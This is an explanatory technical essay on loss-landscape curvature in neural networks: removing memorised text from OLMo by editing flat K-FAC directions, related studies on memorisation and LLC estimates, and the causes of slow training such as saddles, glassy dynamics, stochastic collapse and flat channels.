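The K-FAC edit almost eliminated exact recitation, and few near-copies replaced it. Only 8.8% of the model's continuations of training text could still be turned into the original by changing a quarter of their tokens or fewer. The quotations are the harder test because none of the methods had used them. BalancedSubnet did much worse on them, which suggests that it mostly learned to suppress the sequences on its list.

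The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 amounts to an extra loss of 0.18 per token. The removed components therefore did some work on ordinary text too. To find out what kind of work, Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on a range of tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the prompt contains the answer) | 93–99% |
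| Closed-book questions (the model must recall the answer) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The trivia benchmark TriviaQA can test recalling a fact separately from reading it in the prompt. When the model had to answer from memory, its score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, the score fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%.

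In mathematics, the edit seems to damage mostly calculation. In one word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. Accuracy on computer science questions barely changed, going from 26.1% to 26.3%.

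Accuracy fell more for rare facts than for common ones. It changed by at most a few points for frequently mentioned relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive. The ordering by frequency is only approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the result fits the idea that the flat directions store information the model rarely uses.

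Merullo and colleagues also tried the edit on an image classifier with 86 million weights, after giving 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%, so it must already have contained much of what it needed to recognise the images. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%, though an identical network trained without random labels reached 77.2%.

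Merullo and colleagues trained versions of the classifier with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. More weight decay generally made the curvatures separate memorised images from others more sharply. A possible explanation is that weight decay gradually shrinks towards zero any weight that the data do not keep restoring, but the experiment does not test this.

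### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Isha Garg and colleagues and one by Deepak Ravikumar and colleagues, which found that the loss on a memorised example has unusually high curvature. This makes sense if recalling the example depends on precise settings that a small change would spoil. But then it seems odd that removing flat directions stops a model from reciting memorised examples.

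This is because the studies measure curvature on single examples, while K-FAC averages it over many. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other examples' directions. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A shared direction in which every example has a curvature of 1 averages 1, so it ranks above all 1,000 individual directions. The directions in which a memorised example is very sharp can therefore be flat in the average.

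Flat directions can still matter a lot when an edit removes many of them. If the weights move by 0.5 along one of the individual directions, the loss on one example rises by 12.5 and the average loss rises by only 0.0125. If they move by 0.5 along all thousand, the loss on every example rises by 12.5. The loss on new inputs that use none of these directions doesn't change.

This explanation assumes that memorised examples have separate directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they do, but cautions that word-for-word memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines memorised text in the Pythia models. For sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data, the slope of the loss was on average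 nearly perpendicular to the weight changes caused by other text. For more frequent sequences, other text tended to push the weights in the opposite direction, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed the repetitions to restore them. The assumption of separate directions therefore fits rare sequences better than common ones.

Another complication is that Garg, Ravikumar and their colleagues measured curvature with respect to the inputs, not the weights. Merullo and colleagues mention this in a footnote and consider it unimportant for their point. It does matter for what the weights store, since a network's response to a changed image need not match its response to changed weights. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, describe a partial link between the two. The first layer of a network multiplies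 the input x by weights W, so the slopes of the output with respect to x and to W share a common factor. It follows that

slope with respect to the input ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × slope with respect to the weights

where the double bars measure size. An example that is very sensitive to changes in its input must therefore also be sensitive to changes in the weights, unless W is large or x is small. The reverse doesn't follow. For a squared-error loss that has reached zero, curvature is the square of the slope of the output, so the same relation holds for curvature.

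Language models use a different loss, and Chen and colleagues warn that flatness can mislead with it. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the curvature with respect to the difference in their logits is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A model that recites a passage with near certainty could therefore have low curvature on it even before any averaging. Memorised text may end up in the flat directions partly for this reason. However, Eichin and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the frequently repeated sequences were the most sensitive to changes in the weights, even though the model predicted them best.

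Per-example curvature also has limits as a detector of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, a type of image generator, training images the model has begun to copy have higher curvature than others, but that curvature can't show how often the model will reproduce a particular image.

### Testing the idea with exact curvature

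K-FAC is only an approximation, so a test that doesn't rely on it is useful. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and trained the network until it predicted every label correctly. Then, one layer at a time, they kept only the part of the layer's weights along the k sharpest directions.

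In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, both old and new, but with them the network gave the memorised label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as k increased, and no value of k separated them. Flat directions therefore held the memorised images in the first layer but not in the last.

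Bernstein and colleagues also measured what share of the examples contributes to the curvature along each direction. If cᵢ is the contribution of example i and there are n examples, the share is

(Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

This share equals 1 if all examples contribute equally. With 1,000 examples, it is 0.01 if only ten contribute, all equally, and 0.001 if only one does. In the first layer, the share was about ten times smaller for the flattest directions than for the sharpest. Real images dominated the sharp directions, and noise images contributed mainly to the flat ones. These results directly support the averaging explanation.

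The results were less clear when the memorised images were real photographs with wrong labels. Correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion. Keeping only the sharp directions still reduced memorisation in some layers, but how well this worked depended on the data used to calculate the Fisher matrix. The sharp directions of the whole network favoured the true labels when the sample contained only correctly labelled images, but not when it included wrong labels. This is a practical problem because selecting a correctly labelled sample requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

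Memorised examples don't always have separate directions, either. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image from the network, average accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for a single real image hardly affected the others. The network must have used some of the same mechanisms to memorise different noise images.

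A further experiment tested memorised tasks instead of memorised images. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers (networks of the type behind most language models) to predict y from x after seeing a few (x, y) pairs that followed a hidden linear rule. When training included few different rules, the networks first learned to work out new rules, then lost much of this ability as they memorised the training rules. Removing flat directions from an MLP layer restored about half of the lost performance on new rules but worsened performance on the memorised ones. The same edit to an attention layer in the same part of the network only made performance worse.

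Bernstein and colleagues also explain mathematically why such edits remove useful knowledge along with noise. In a simple linear model with d noise features of variance 1 and an effective sample of m examples, a useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance is above 1 + √(d/m). With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. A weaker feature mixes with the noise, so removing the low-variance directions also removes part of that feature. When there are few wrong labels, the best choice in this model is to remove nothing. The same mixing may explain why OLMo lost rare facts, though a language model is far more complicated than this linear one.

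### Is curvature really what separates memorised text?

Singular-value pruning, which does not measure curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0%, slightly below the 3.4% of the K-FAC edit, and raised perplexity less. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the strongest components of a matrix tend to line up with its sharp directions, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC did better in two other comparisons. In a version of OLMo with 1 billion weights, it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for singular-value pruning. In the image classifier, it recovered the correct label on 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9%. Measuring curvature therefore seems to help, but the fall in recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% under K-FAC is weak evidence that curvature is the main thing separating memorised text from the rest.

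Merullo and colleagues describe their method as working without labelled examples of memorised text. This is true of the curvature calculation, but they chose the layers and the threshold by trying many combinations and checking which ones reduced recitation. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where they work, says the same. The edit also worked on quotations, so it did not merely fit the sequences used for this search. But the results are about three layers that the search picked out, and they don't establish that flat directions throughout the model hold memorised text.

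A more basic objection is that memorised text and general language ability may not be separable in an ordinary network. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 sequences repeated 128 times. The repeated sequences were ordinary stories in one version and contained strings of random tokens in another. Ghosal and colleagues then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated sequences. One method removed the random strings very effectively, with little damage to the model. The repeated stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage.

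This makes sense, because a model's knowledge of grammar and plot can help it memorise a story but not a random string. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent reuses general features for memorisation even when it could use separate ones. Evidence from random labels and random strings may therefore make memorisation look easier to isolate than it is for most memorised text. However, Ghosal and colleagues removed whole neurons, and each neuron can contribute to many directions, so two kinds of content could share neurons and still lie along different directions.

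How well memorized text can be separated from general ability also depends on how the model was trained. Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated sequence its own set of extra neurons during training. Removing those neurons afterwards closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and the remaining model predicted new text as well as a normally trained one.

Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation and basic grammar developed together in Pythia-1B. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorise, and its score on a grammar test had reached its first plateau. Yet setting far less than 0.1% of the finished model's weights to zero stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages and raised its loss on comparable unmemorised text by less than 0.1. In models with up to 1 billion weights,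 disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) was enough to stop the recitation.

An edit that stops recitation may not have removed the stored text. Recitation may depend on a shared step, such as recognising the opening of a familiar passage, and disabling that step would make many passages inaccessible without erasing them. It seems implausible that a single attention head held all the memorised text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed memories from OLMo, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back. A better test would compare how quickly the edited model relearns a supposedly deleted passage with how quickly it learns a similar one it has never seen.

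### Comparing the LLC with a known mechanism

If curvature and degeneracy show where a network stores a skill, they should agree with what researchers find by examining the network's internal components. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this on Pythia-1B, using the task of closing nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )", where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open.

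Ji and colleagues first identified the parts of the model that do this task without using any geometry. They disabled each of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers, traced how information moved between them, and found 26 that carry out the task in five stages. Some of these parts track which brackets are open. Removing this information from their outputs cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information left it at about 60%. This is convincing evidence that the 26 parts use the information attributed to them.

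Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each part separately by changing only that part's weights. They found that the usual sampling method moves weights by several times their typical size, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the trained network. They avoided this by sampling only in a region where the predictions stay nearly the same.

In the finished model, parts with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger effects when disabled. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues had identified the mechanism on artificial strings, so the model may use a different one on natural text, but the lower correlation is still a reason to be cautious about applying the result more widely.

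Agreement during training was also weaker than it first appears. Between neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of the model), changes in a part's total Fisher curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling that part. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the part's own effect with the typical effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the parts share, and is little help in identifying which part is learning to match brackets.

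Within the region they allowed, the LLC estimate turned out to be almost entirely a count of curvatures:

estimate ≈ ½ Σ th²κᵢ / (1 + th²κᵢ)

Here κᵢ is the Fisher curvature along direction i, and t and h are again the sampler's preference for low loss and its range. If th² is 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 adds 0.495 to the estimate, one with 0.0001 adds 0.25, and one with 0.000001 adds only 0.005. So the estimate counts the directions with curvature well above 1/(th²), at about half a point each. Ji and colleagues found no gap in the curvatures that would give a natural cutoff, so the estimate keeps growing as t rises. This supports Vaintrob's doubts about treating such an estimate as a fixed property of a network.

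The count was more specific to individual parts than total curvature, but it did poorly on the parts that mattered most. Across training, changes in the count correlated with changes in effect at 0.47 for the 118 parts outside the bracket mechanism, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the parts in the mechanism grow more important by making stronger use of directions already included in the count, which doesn't increase it.

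The curvature of individual parts also did not show how those parts work together. The eight attention heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so disabling all of them does far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Changes in the sum of the heads' individual curvatures correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). Relying only on the curvature of individual heads would therefore seriously underestimate how much the model depends on this layer. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so these figures may not be typical.

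### Symmetry, disuse and rare use

A direction can be flat because of a symmetry in the network, because no example in the data uses it, or because only a few do. The average curvature is close to zero in all three cases, but each case implies something different about what the network has learned.

Moving along a symmetry changes the weights without changing the output for any input. In the two-weight network, the curve ab = 1 is such a symmetry, and a position along it stores nothing about the task. Deleting a flat direction can still do damage here, so damage after a deletion does not prove that the deleted direction stored anything. At (10, 0.1), the flat direction is proportional to (10, −0.1). Removing the weights' component along it leaves about (0.002, 0.2), so the network now multiplies its input by 0.0004 instead of 1. This happens because the flat direction follows the curve only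 for very small steps, and the deletion is a large step. Bernstein and colleagues point out the same mismatch in their own method, which chooses directions by their effect close to the trained weights and then moves the weights a long way.

Moving the weights along an unused direction would change the network's output on some possible inputs, but not on any in the data. For example, some pixels are blank in every training image of a handwritten digit. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights attached to those pixels is always zero, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. These weights store nothing the network has learned, but they would affect its output for a digit written in the corner of the image.

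A rarely used direction affects a few examples strongly and the rest hardly at all. Most of the evidence for memorised text and rare facts in flat directions concerns this case. One can recognise it by changing the weights slightly along the direction and measuring the loss on each example separately. For a symmetry or an unused direction, the loss doesn't change on any example in the data. One can distinguish these two using inputs unlike the data, because only an unused direction will affect some of them.

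Whether a direction looks unused or rarely used depends on the sample. Twenty million tokens make up about 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If only one document in a million relies on a direction, the sample will probably contain none of them, so the direction will look unused. Directions that a model needs only for Spanish will also look unused in a sample of English text.

A direction that matters only for sums would look flat in a sample with little arithmetic, whether it held memorised answers or part of a general method for adding. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these their edit removed from OLMo. One way to find out would be to test the original and edited models on sums that never appeared in the training data. If only the original gets them right, the edit has damaged a method and not just a store of answers.

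## Why does training slow down?

A network can stop improving while its error is still large, and its weights can keep moving long after the error is close to zero. How fast the network learns depends on the size of the error, how strongly its output responds to that error, and the noise in the training steps. The two-weight network shows the first two effects without any noise.

### Waiting near a saddle

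The two-weight network multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are very small, the weights follow

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

One unit of time is 1/h steps, where h is the learning rate, so it takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Write u for the product ab. It changes at the rate

du/dt = b × da/dt + a × db/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

The factor s − u is the error, and a² + b² is how strongly the output responds to it. If the two weights are equal, which Saxe and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights, then a² + b² = 2u and

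du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Near zero, u grows in proportion to its own size, so it starts very slowly. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

and u reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For u₀ = 0.001, this time is 3.45 when s = 1 and 23.0 when s = 0.1. The network therefore learns strong relationships between inputs and outputs before weak ones.

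For s = 1, u takes 2.35 units of time to climb from 0.001 to 0.1, and the loss is then still 81% of its initial value. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes another 2.20. If u₀ is a thousand times smaller, the time to reach the halfway point doubles to 6.91, but that second climb still takes 2.20. The length of the plateau therefore depends on how close to the saddle training began, as well as on the data.

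If the data contain both components, with s = 1 and s = 0.1, then by time 7 the network has learned 99.9% of the first but only 4% of the second. The total loss has fallen from 0.504 to 0.0046, but it doesn't reach 0.0037 until time 14. All of the remaining loss is reducible, and the network is already reducing it.

### The tangent kernel

The factor a² + b² is the simplest case of the tangent kernel. For a network with output f, the kernel for two inputs x and x′ is

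K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The kernel gives the effect on the output for x of a small training step that corrects an error on x′. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) credits this kernel to Jacot and colleagues in 2018, whose theory replaces a network with an approximation that is linear in its weights.

That approximation works when the kernel hardly changes during training. In the two-weight network with s = 1, the kernel grows from 0.002 at the start to 2 at the solution. If it stayed at 0.002, halving the error would take 347 units of time instead of about 3.45.

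A high-loss region can be viscous in the sense that the output u barely responds to a large error. At u = 0.001, the error is 0.999 and the kernel is 0.002, so u changes at a rate of about 0.002. The rate is the same at u = 0.999, where the kernel is 1.998, but there u changes slowly because the error is only 0.001. If we treat the error as a force, the drag coefficient is 1/(a² + b²), which is 500 at the start and about 0.5 near the solution.

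This drag applies only to the output. Each weight still moves by the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which is small near the saddle. The delay therefore appears as a small slope in weight space and a weak response in output space. The slope is also small in a network that has finished learning, but measuring the error and the kernel separately distinguishes the two cases.

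Training leaves the point (3, 0) at once, despite a loss of 0.5, because the kernel there is 9, compared with 0.002 at the start of this example.

### Deeper networks

Suppose the network multiplies its input by D equal weights instead of two. According to Saxe and colleagues, u then follows

du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

At u = 0.001, the rate at which u changes is the error multiplied by 1 for a single weight, 0.002 for two and 0.0003 for three. A network with one weight has no plateau. With three, the curvature at the saddle is zero in every direction, so the loss is initially flat even along the path of descent. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, u takes 9.1 units of time to reach half its final value with three weights. Making u₀ a thousand times smaller raises this to about 99, compared with 6.91 for two weights starting from the same u₀.

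Depth doesn't have to make learning slow. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. Learning time kept growing with depth when the networks started from ordinary random weights, but it levelled off when they chose starting weights that kept the components of the task from interfering with one another.

Training slows down because a product of many random matrices shrinks most directions almost to nothing and greatly stretches a few, so the early layers get almost no gradient from most of the errors at the output. Initializing the weights as random orthogonal matrices, which leave all lengths unchanged, removed the extra delay. Every run used the same digits, so the delay came from the starting weights rather than from anything especially hard to learn in the data.

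Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with one nonlinear hidden layer on an artificial dataset of 32 items arranged in a family tree. Its learning curves resembled those of the linear networks, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* still uses deep linear networks as a manageable model of how depth affects learning. These networks are good evidence that a plateau can hide ordinary progress, but they can't show how many plateaus in large networks have this cause.

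### Slowing down on the way to low loss

Training usually slows down again as the loss approaches its final level. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) studied this slowdown using methods from the physics of glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into a crystal, and the molecules keep rearranging ever more slowly. Training is similar in that the weights start random and then move towards low loss with some noise.

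In four kinds of network trained at a fixed learning rate, from small ones to an image classifier with about 20 million weights, the loss changed little for a short period. It then fell by roughly equal amounts each time the number of steps grew by the same factor. For example, if the first 1,000 steps of this phase lowered the loss by some amount, the next equal fall would take many thousands. The fall slowed sharply once the training loss was close to zero.

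Baity-Jesi and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved between a waiting time t_w and a later time t_w + t:

Δ = average over all weights of [w(t_w + t) − w(t_w)]²

While the loss was falling, the weights took longer to move a given distance the longer the network had already trained. Physicists call this ageing. In most of the networks, the ageing stopped near zero loss. The weights kept drifting at a rate that depended mainly on the strength of the noise, as they would on the floor of a wide valley.

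Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that training slows down because of a growing number of flat directions. They argue against the explanation that the weights are stuck in one valley until noise carries them over a barrier into the next, because crossing large barriers would have taken far longer than the training they observed. A very wide network that should have no barriers also slowed down in the same way.

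This argument is convincing about barriers but less so about the growing number of flat directions, because that number was inferred from the curves, not counted. A landscape with fixed curvatures could produce similar curves. In a bowl with curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the distance to the minimum along these three directions after 10 units of time is 0.005%, 37% and 90% of its starting value. Nearly all the remaining movement is in the flatter directions, so it slows as training continues. If each tenfold range of curvatures contributes equally to the loss, the loss falls by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in time.

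Flat directions like these can correspond to content the network hasn't learned. Suppose a rule applies to one example in 1,000, and each of those examples has a curvature of 1 in the direction the network must move to learn the rule. The average curvature in that direction is 0.001, so halving the error takes 693 units of time. It would take 0.69 units if every example used the rule.

### Is a slow network like glass?

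Baity-Jesi and colleagues found typical glass-like behaviour only when they reduced their widest network to 10 hidden units. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its weights seemed to get temporarily trapped. They suggest there are two phases, an easy one for networks large enough to fit the data and a hard one for networks that are too small.

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) compared neural networks in more detail with structural glasses, in which particles block one another's movement. They used about 10,000 networks with up to 35,000 weights each, and trained most of the networks to tell even digits from odd ones. After ordinary training, they switched to gradient descent with added noise, using a temperature parameter to set the noise's strength. They then measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move more than a small set distance.

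In a structural glass, the equivalent time grows towards infinity as the temperature falls towards a value above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no sign of this in neural networks. At high temperatures, halving the temperature doubled the time, as it would for particles drifting freely. At low temperatures, the time levelled off in small networks and in those with a penalty on large weights. In networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly, it kept doubling with each halving of the temperature and became infinite only at zero temperature, where there was no slope or noise left to move the weights.

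They also found no caging, the temporary trapping of a particle by its neighbours. They suggest this is because low-loss regions have irregular shapes and no typical size, so there is no typical distance at which the weights would reach an edge. The networks still resembled glass in some ways. At low temperatures the weights split into a more mobile and a less mobile group, and the small and penalised networks aged.

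The large networks did not age, which is compatible with the 2018 results because Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after the loss was almost zero, the point at which Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw ageing stop. The results for small networks are harder to reconcile. The weights' movement levelled off briefly at low temperatures, but this also happened without noise, so Kerr Winter and Janssen attribute it to the slope of the landscape, not to trapping. The two groups used different losses and kinds of noise, and either could explain the disagreement.

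Kerr Winter and Janssen note that one could define a drag as 1 divided by the learning rate, but see "no real justification" for a viscosity in a system without particles or a surrounding fluid. They seem right about the movement of the weights. The output's weak response near a saddle is a better candidate for the term because it varies from place to place and can be measured.

### Degenerate points without noise

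Gradient noise often helps weights leave flat regions, but it can be absent where it would be useful. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by w, the correct factor is 0, and the labels contain random errors e. At w = 0, the slope on one example is −ex, so the weight keeps moving even at the best setting. If the network multiplies by w² instead, the slope is 2w(w²x − e)x, which is zero on every example at w = 0, so the noise vanishes at the same point as the curvature.

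*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies models with one or two weights trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which uses small random batches. It shows that the variance of the noise near a critical point is proportional to the curvature. Approaching a degenerate minimum is slow even without noise. Moving from w = 0.1 to w = 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time if the loss is ½w², but 2,475 if it is ½w⁴.

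In one experiment, the minima formed a line, with a more degenerate minimum at one point on it. When the loss curved upwards on either side of the line, noise kept pushing the weights off it, and the slope then carried them towards that point in a zigzag. When the line was degenerate in both directions, the weights stopped near it and got no closer to that point, although no barrier blocked them. Bayesian theory predicts that probability will concentrate at that point in both cases.

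The loss was the same everywhere on the line, so a network whose weights were stuck there had essentially nothing left to learn. At a saddle, the same lack of noise would keep a network from learning something it otherwise could. It is uncertain whether this happens in large networks, since people usually stop training them before they reach any critical point.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also pull weights into a degenerate region. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters, whichever examples it draws. In the two-weight network, a = b = 0 is such a set. In a larger network, if a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, they stay zero, and two identical units stay identical.

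Close to such a set, the noise is proportional to the distance from the set, so it multiplies that distance instead of adding to it. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so over many steps the weight almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even though the average factor is 1.05. Chen and colleagues prove that such noise can hold training at a saddle or even a local maximum.

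Under certain assumptions about the form of the noise, adding noise of strength ζ to the equation for u lowers the typical growth rate near zero from 2s to 2s − hζ², where h is the learning rate. The network therefore never learns a component with s below hζ²/2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ζ = 2, this threshold is 0.2, so the network learns the component with s = 1 but not the one with s = 0.1. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the threshold to 0.02, so the network can learn both.

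The weaker component will still take a long time to recover. After 50 units of time at the higher learning rate, its u is typically about 22,000 times smaller than at the start. Returning to its starting value takes another 62.5 units at the lower rate, where each unit takes ten times as many steps.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Many hidden units in the same layer ended up with nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units. Smaller batches are noisier, but changing the batch size had no such simple effect, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

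In both classifiers, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the networks kept changing. The longer Chen and colleagues continued training at the high learning rate, the fewer distinct units remained, and the higher the test accuracy was after they lowered the rate. This collapse may have improved accuracy, but something else that happens during long training could have caused both.

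Stochastic collapse leaves part of the training data's structure unlearned, which may help the network generalize. In a simplified model where the training labels contained random errors, the weakest components were mostly noise. Networks that never learned them had a higher training loss but did better on new data.

### Drifting through low-loss regions

Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain late slowing by comparing the low-loss region to a porous rock, through which a particle can travel only along narrow connected paths. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as t^(1/2). They propose that late in training it grows as

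distance ∝ t^(d/2λ)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the weights spread through the places they can reach. They argue that d can't exceed λ, so the movement is at most as fast as ordinary diffusion. On this account, a region with a low λ has a large volume of good weights in which SGD spreads slowly.

In a 1-million-weight language model trained on children's stories, the distance the weights moved grew as the number of training steps to the power of 0.33. Ten times as many steps would take the weights 2.1 times as far, compared with 3.2 times in ordinary diffusion. For ResNet-18, the exponent was 0.004, so ten times as many steps would add less than 1% to the distance.

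The formula fitted the measured distances very well, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d from the measured exponent and λ, so a good fit shows only that distance follows a power law, whatever the value of λ. Finding that d is below λ is the same as finding an exponent below ½. The results are good evidence that the weights move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, but not that degeneracy is the reason. They also report a strong correlation between the average λ and the total distance moved in networks trained on handwritten digits. This is more relevant to whether degeneracy is the cause, though it applies to large batches and low learning rates. They say the theory is incomplete for optimisers such as Adam.

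### Channels that look like minima

Training can appear to have reached a minimum when it is in a long channel where the loss keeps falling, but ever more slowly. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) reports such channels. Along each one, the incoming weights of two hidden units converge, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

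This works because the difference between two nearly equal units, multiplied by a large number, approximates a derivative. For a unit that computes σ(z), the pair contributes roughly

[σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)] / 2ε

which approaches the slope of σ at z as ε shrinks. The two units together can then compute something that neither could compute alone. In practice, the pair acts as a gated linear unit, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through.

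As ε shrinks, the outgoing weights grow as 1/ε and the remaining excess loss falls as ε². The slope along the channel falls as ε³, so it becomes a thousand times smaller when the outgoing weights grow tenfold. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about three times as long as all the training in the channel so far.

The curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε². Ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable once the top curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so it gets stuck near that point. The network has not reached a minimum there, although it appears to be at a flat one with weights of ordinary size. When Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly reduced ε by hand and continued training, the loss kept falling.

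Small networks trained from random starting weights entered these channels in a substantial share of runs, more often when the target function was rough. Losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. A network usually has little left to learn in a channel, since it already approximates the gated unit well near the entrance. Martinelli and colleagues expect to find channels in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are in those models.

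Training can also stop while part of a network's capacity is wasted. In tests with one to five hidden units and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), 10–30% of runs ended with duplicate units, leaving a network that computes only what a smaller one could. These outcomes almost disappeared when the units had bias terms.

### Does progress come from sharp or flat directions?

If training makes little progress in flat directions, one might expect to learn the most about a network from its sharp ones. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the few directions with the highest curvature, and suggested that learning might happen in those directions.

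*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested this by restricting the directions of the training updates. After a period of normal training, the loss stopped falling when updates followed only the sharpest directions. When updates followed all the other directions instead, the loss fell as it did with ordinary SGD. Most of the gradient therefore did little to reduce the loss.

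This is possible because steps in a sharp direction can cancel out. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100, the learning rate is 0.019, and the weights are 0.01 from the minimum in that direction. Each step carries them past the minimum to 0.009 on the other side, and noise pushes them back out. Another direction has a steady slope of only 0.1. The sharp direction accounts for 99% of the squared length of the gradient, but reaching its minimum would lower the loss by only 0.005. The gentle slope lowers the loss by 0.019 in 100 steps. The loss surface is like a river valley, with steep walls and a gentle descent along the river.

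The sharp directions still matter for stability. In the 2025 paper's experiments, networks trained from the start without them often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SGD, but training frequently became unstable at higher learning rates. The accuracy tests used small networks and a small set of images, so the results could be different in a large language model.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) seems to report the opposite. In an experiment that followed one by Song and colleagues, among others, SGD made no progress when restricted to a set of directions that the paper also calls the bulk, unless the set was very large. Training in the remaining directions worked about as well as normal. But this bulk consists of directions in which a small change to the starting weights survives training almost unchanged. A direction can have little curvature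 in the Hessian without having this property, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Late progress seems to happen along flat directions, at least in small networks. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that OLMo lost rare facts when they removed its flat directions. When few examples need a piece of content, the loss slopes only gently in the directions that encode it, so a network may learn it slowly while the gradient points mostly in other directions.

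### When a slowdown means that something is missing

A slow network has something left to learn only if some of its loss is reducible, and its speed doesn't measure that. The answer depends on what is slowing it down:

| Where training slows | Cause | Is anything left to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Near a saddle | Output barely responds to the error | Yes |
| Partway down, in flat directions | Small slope | Often, especially weak or rare patterns |
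| At zero training loss | No error | Not from the training data |
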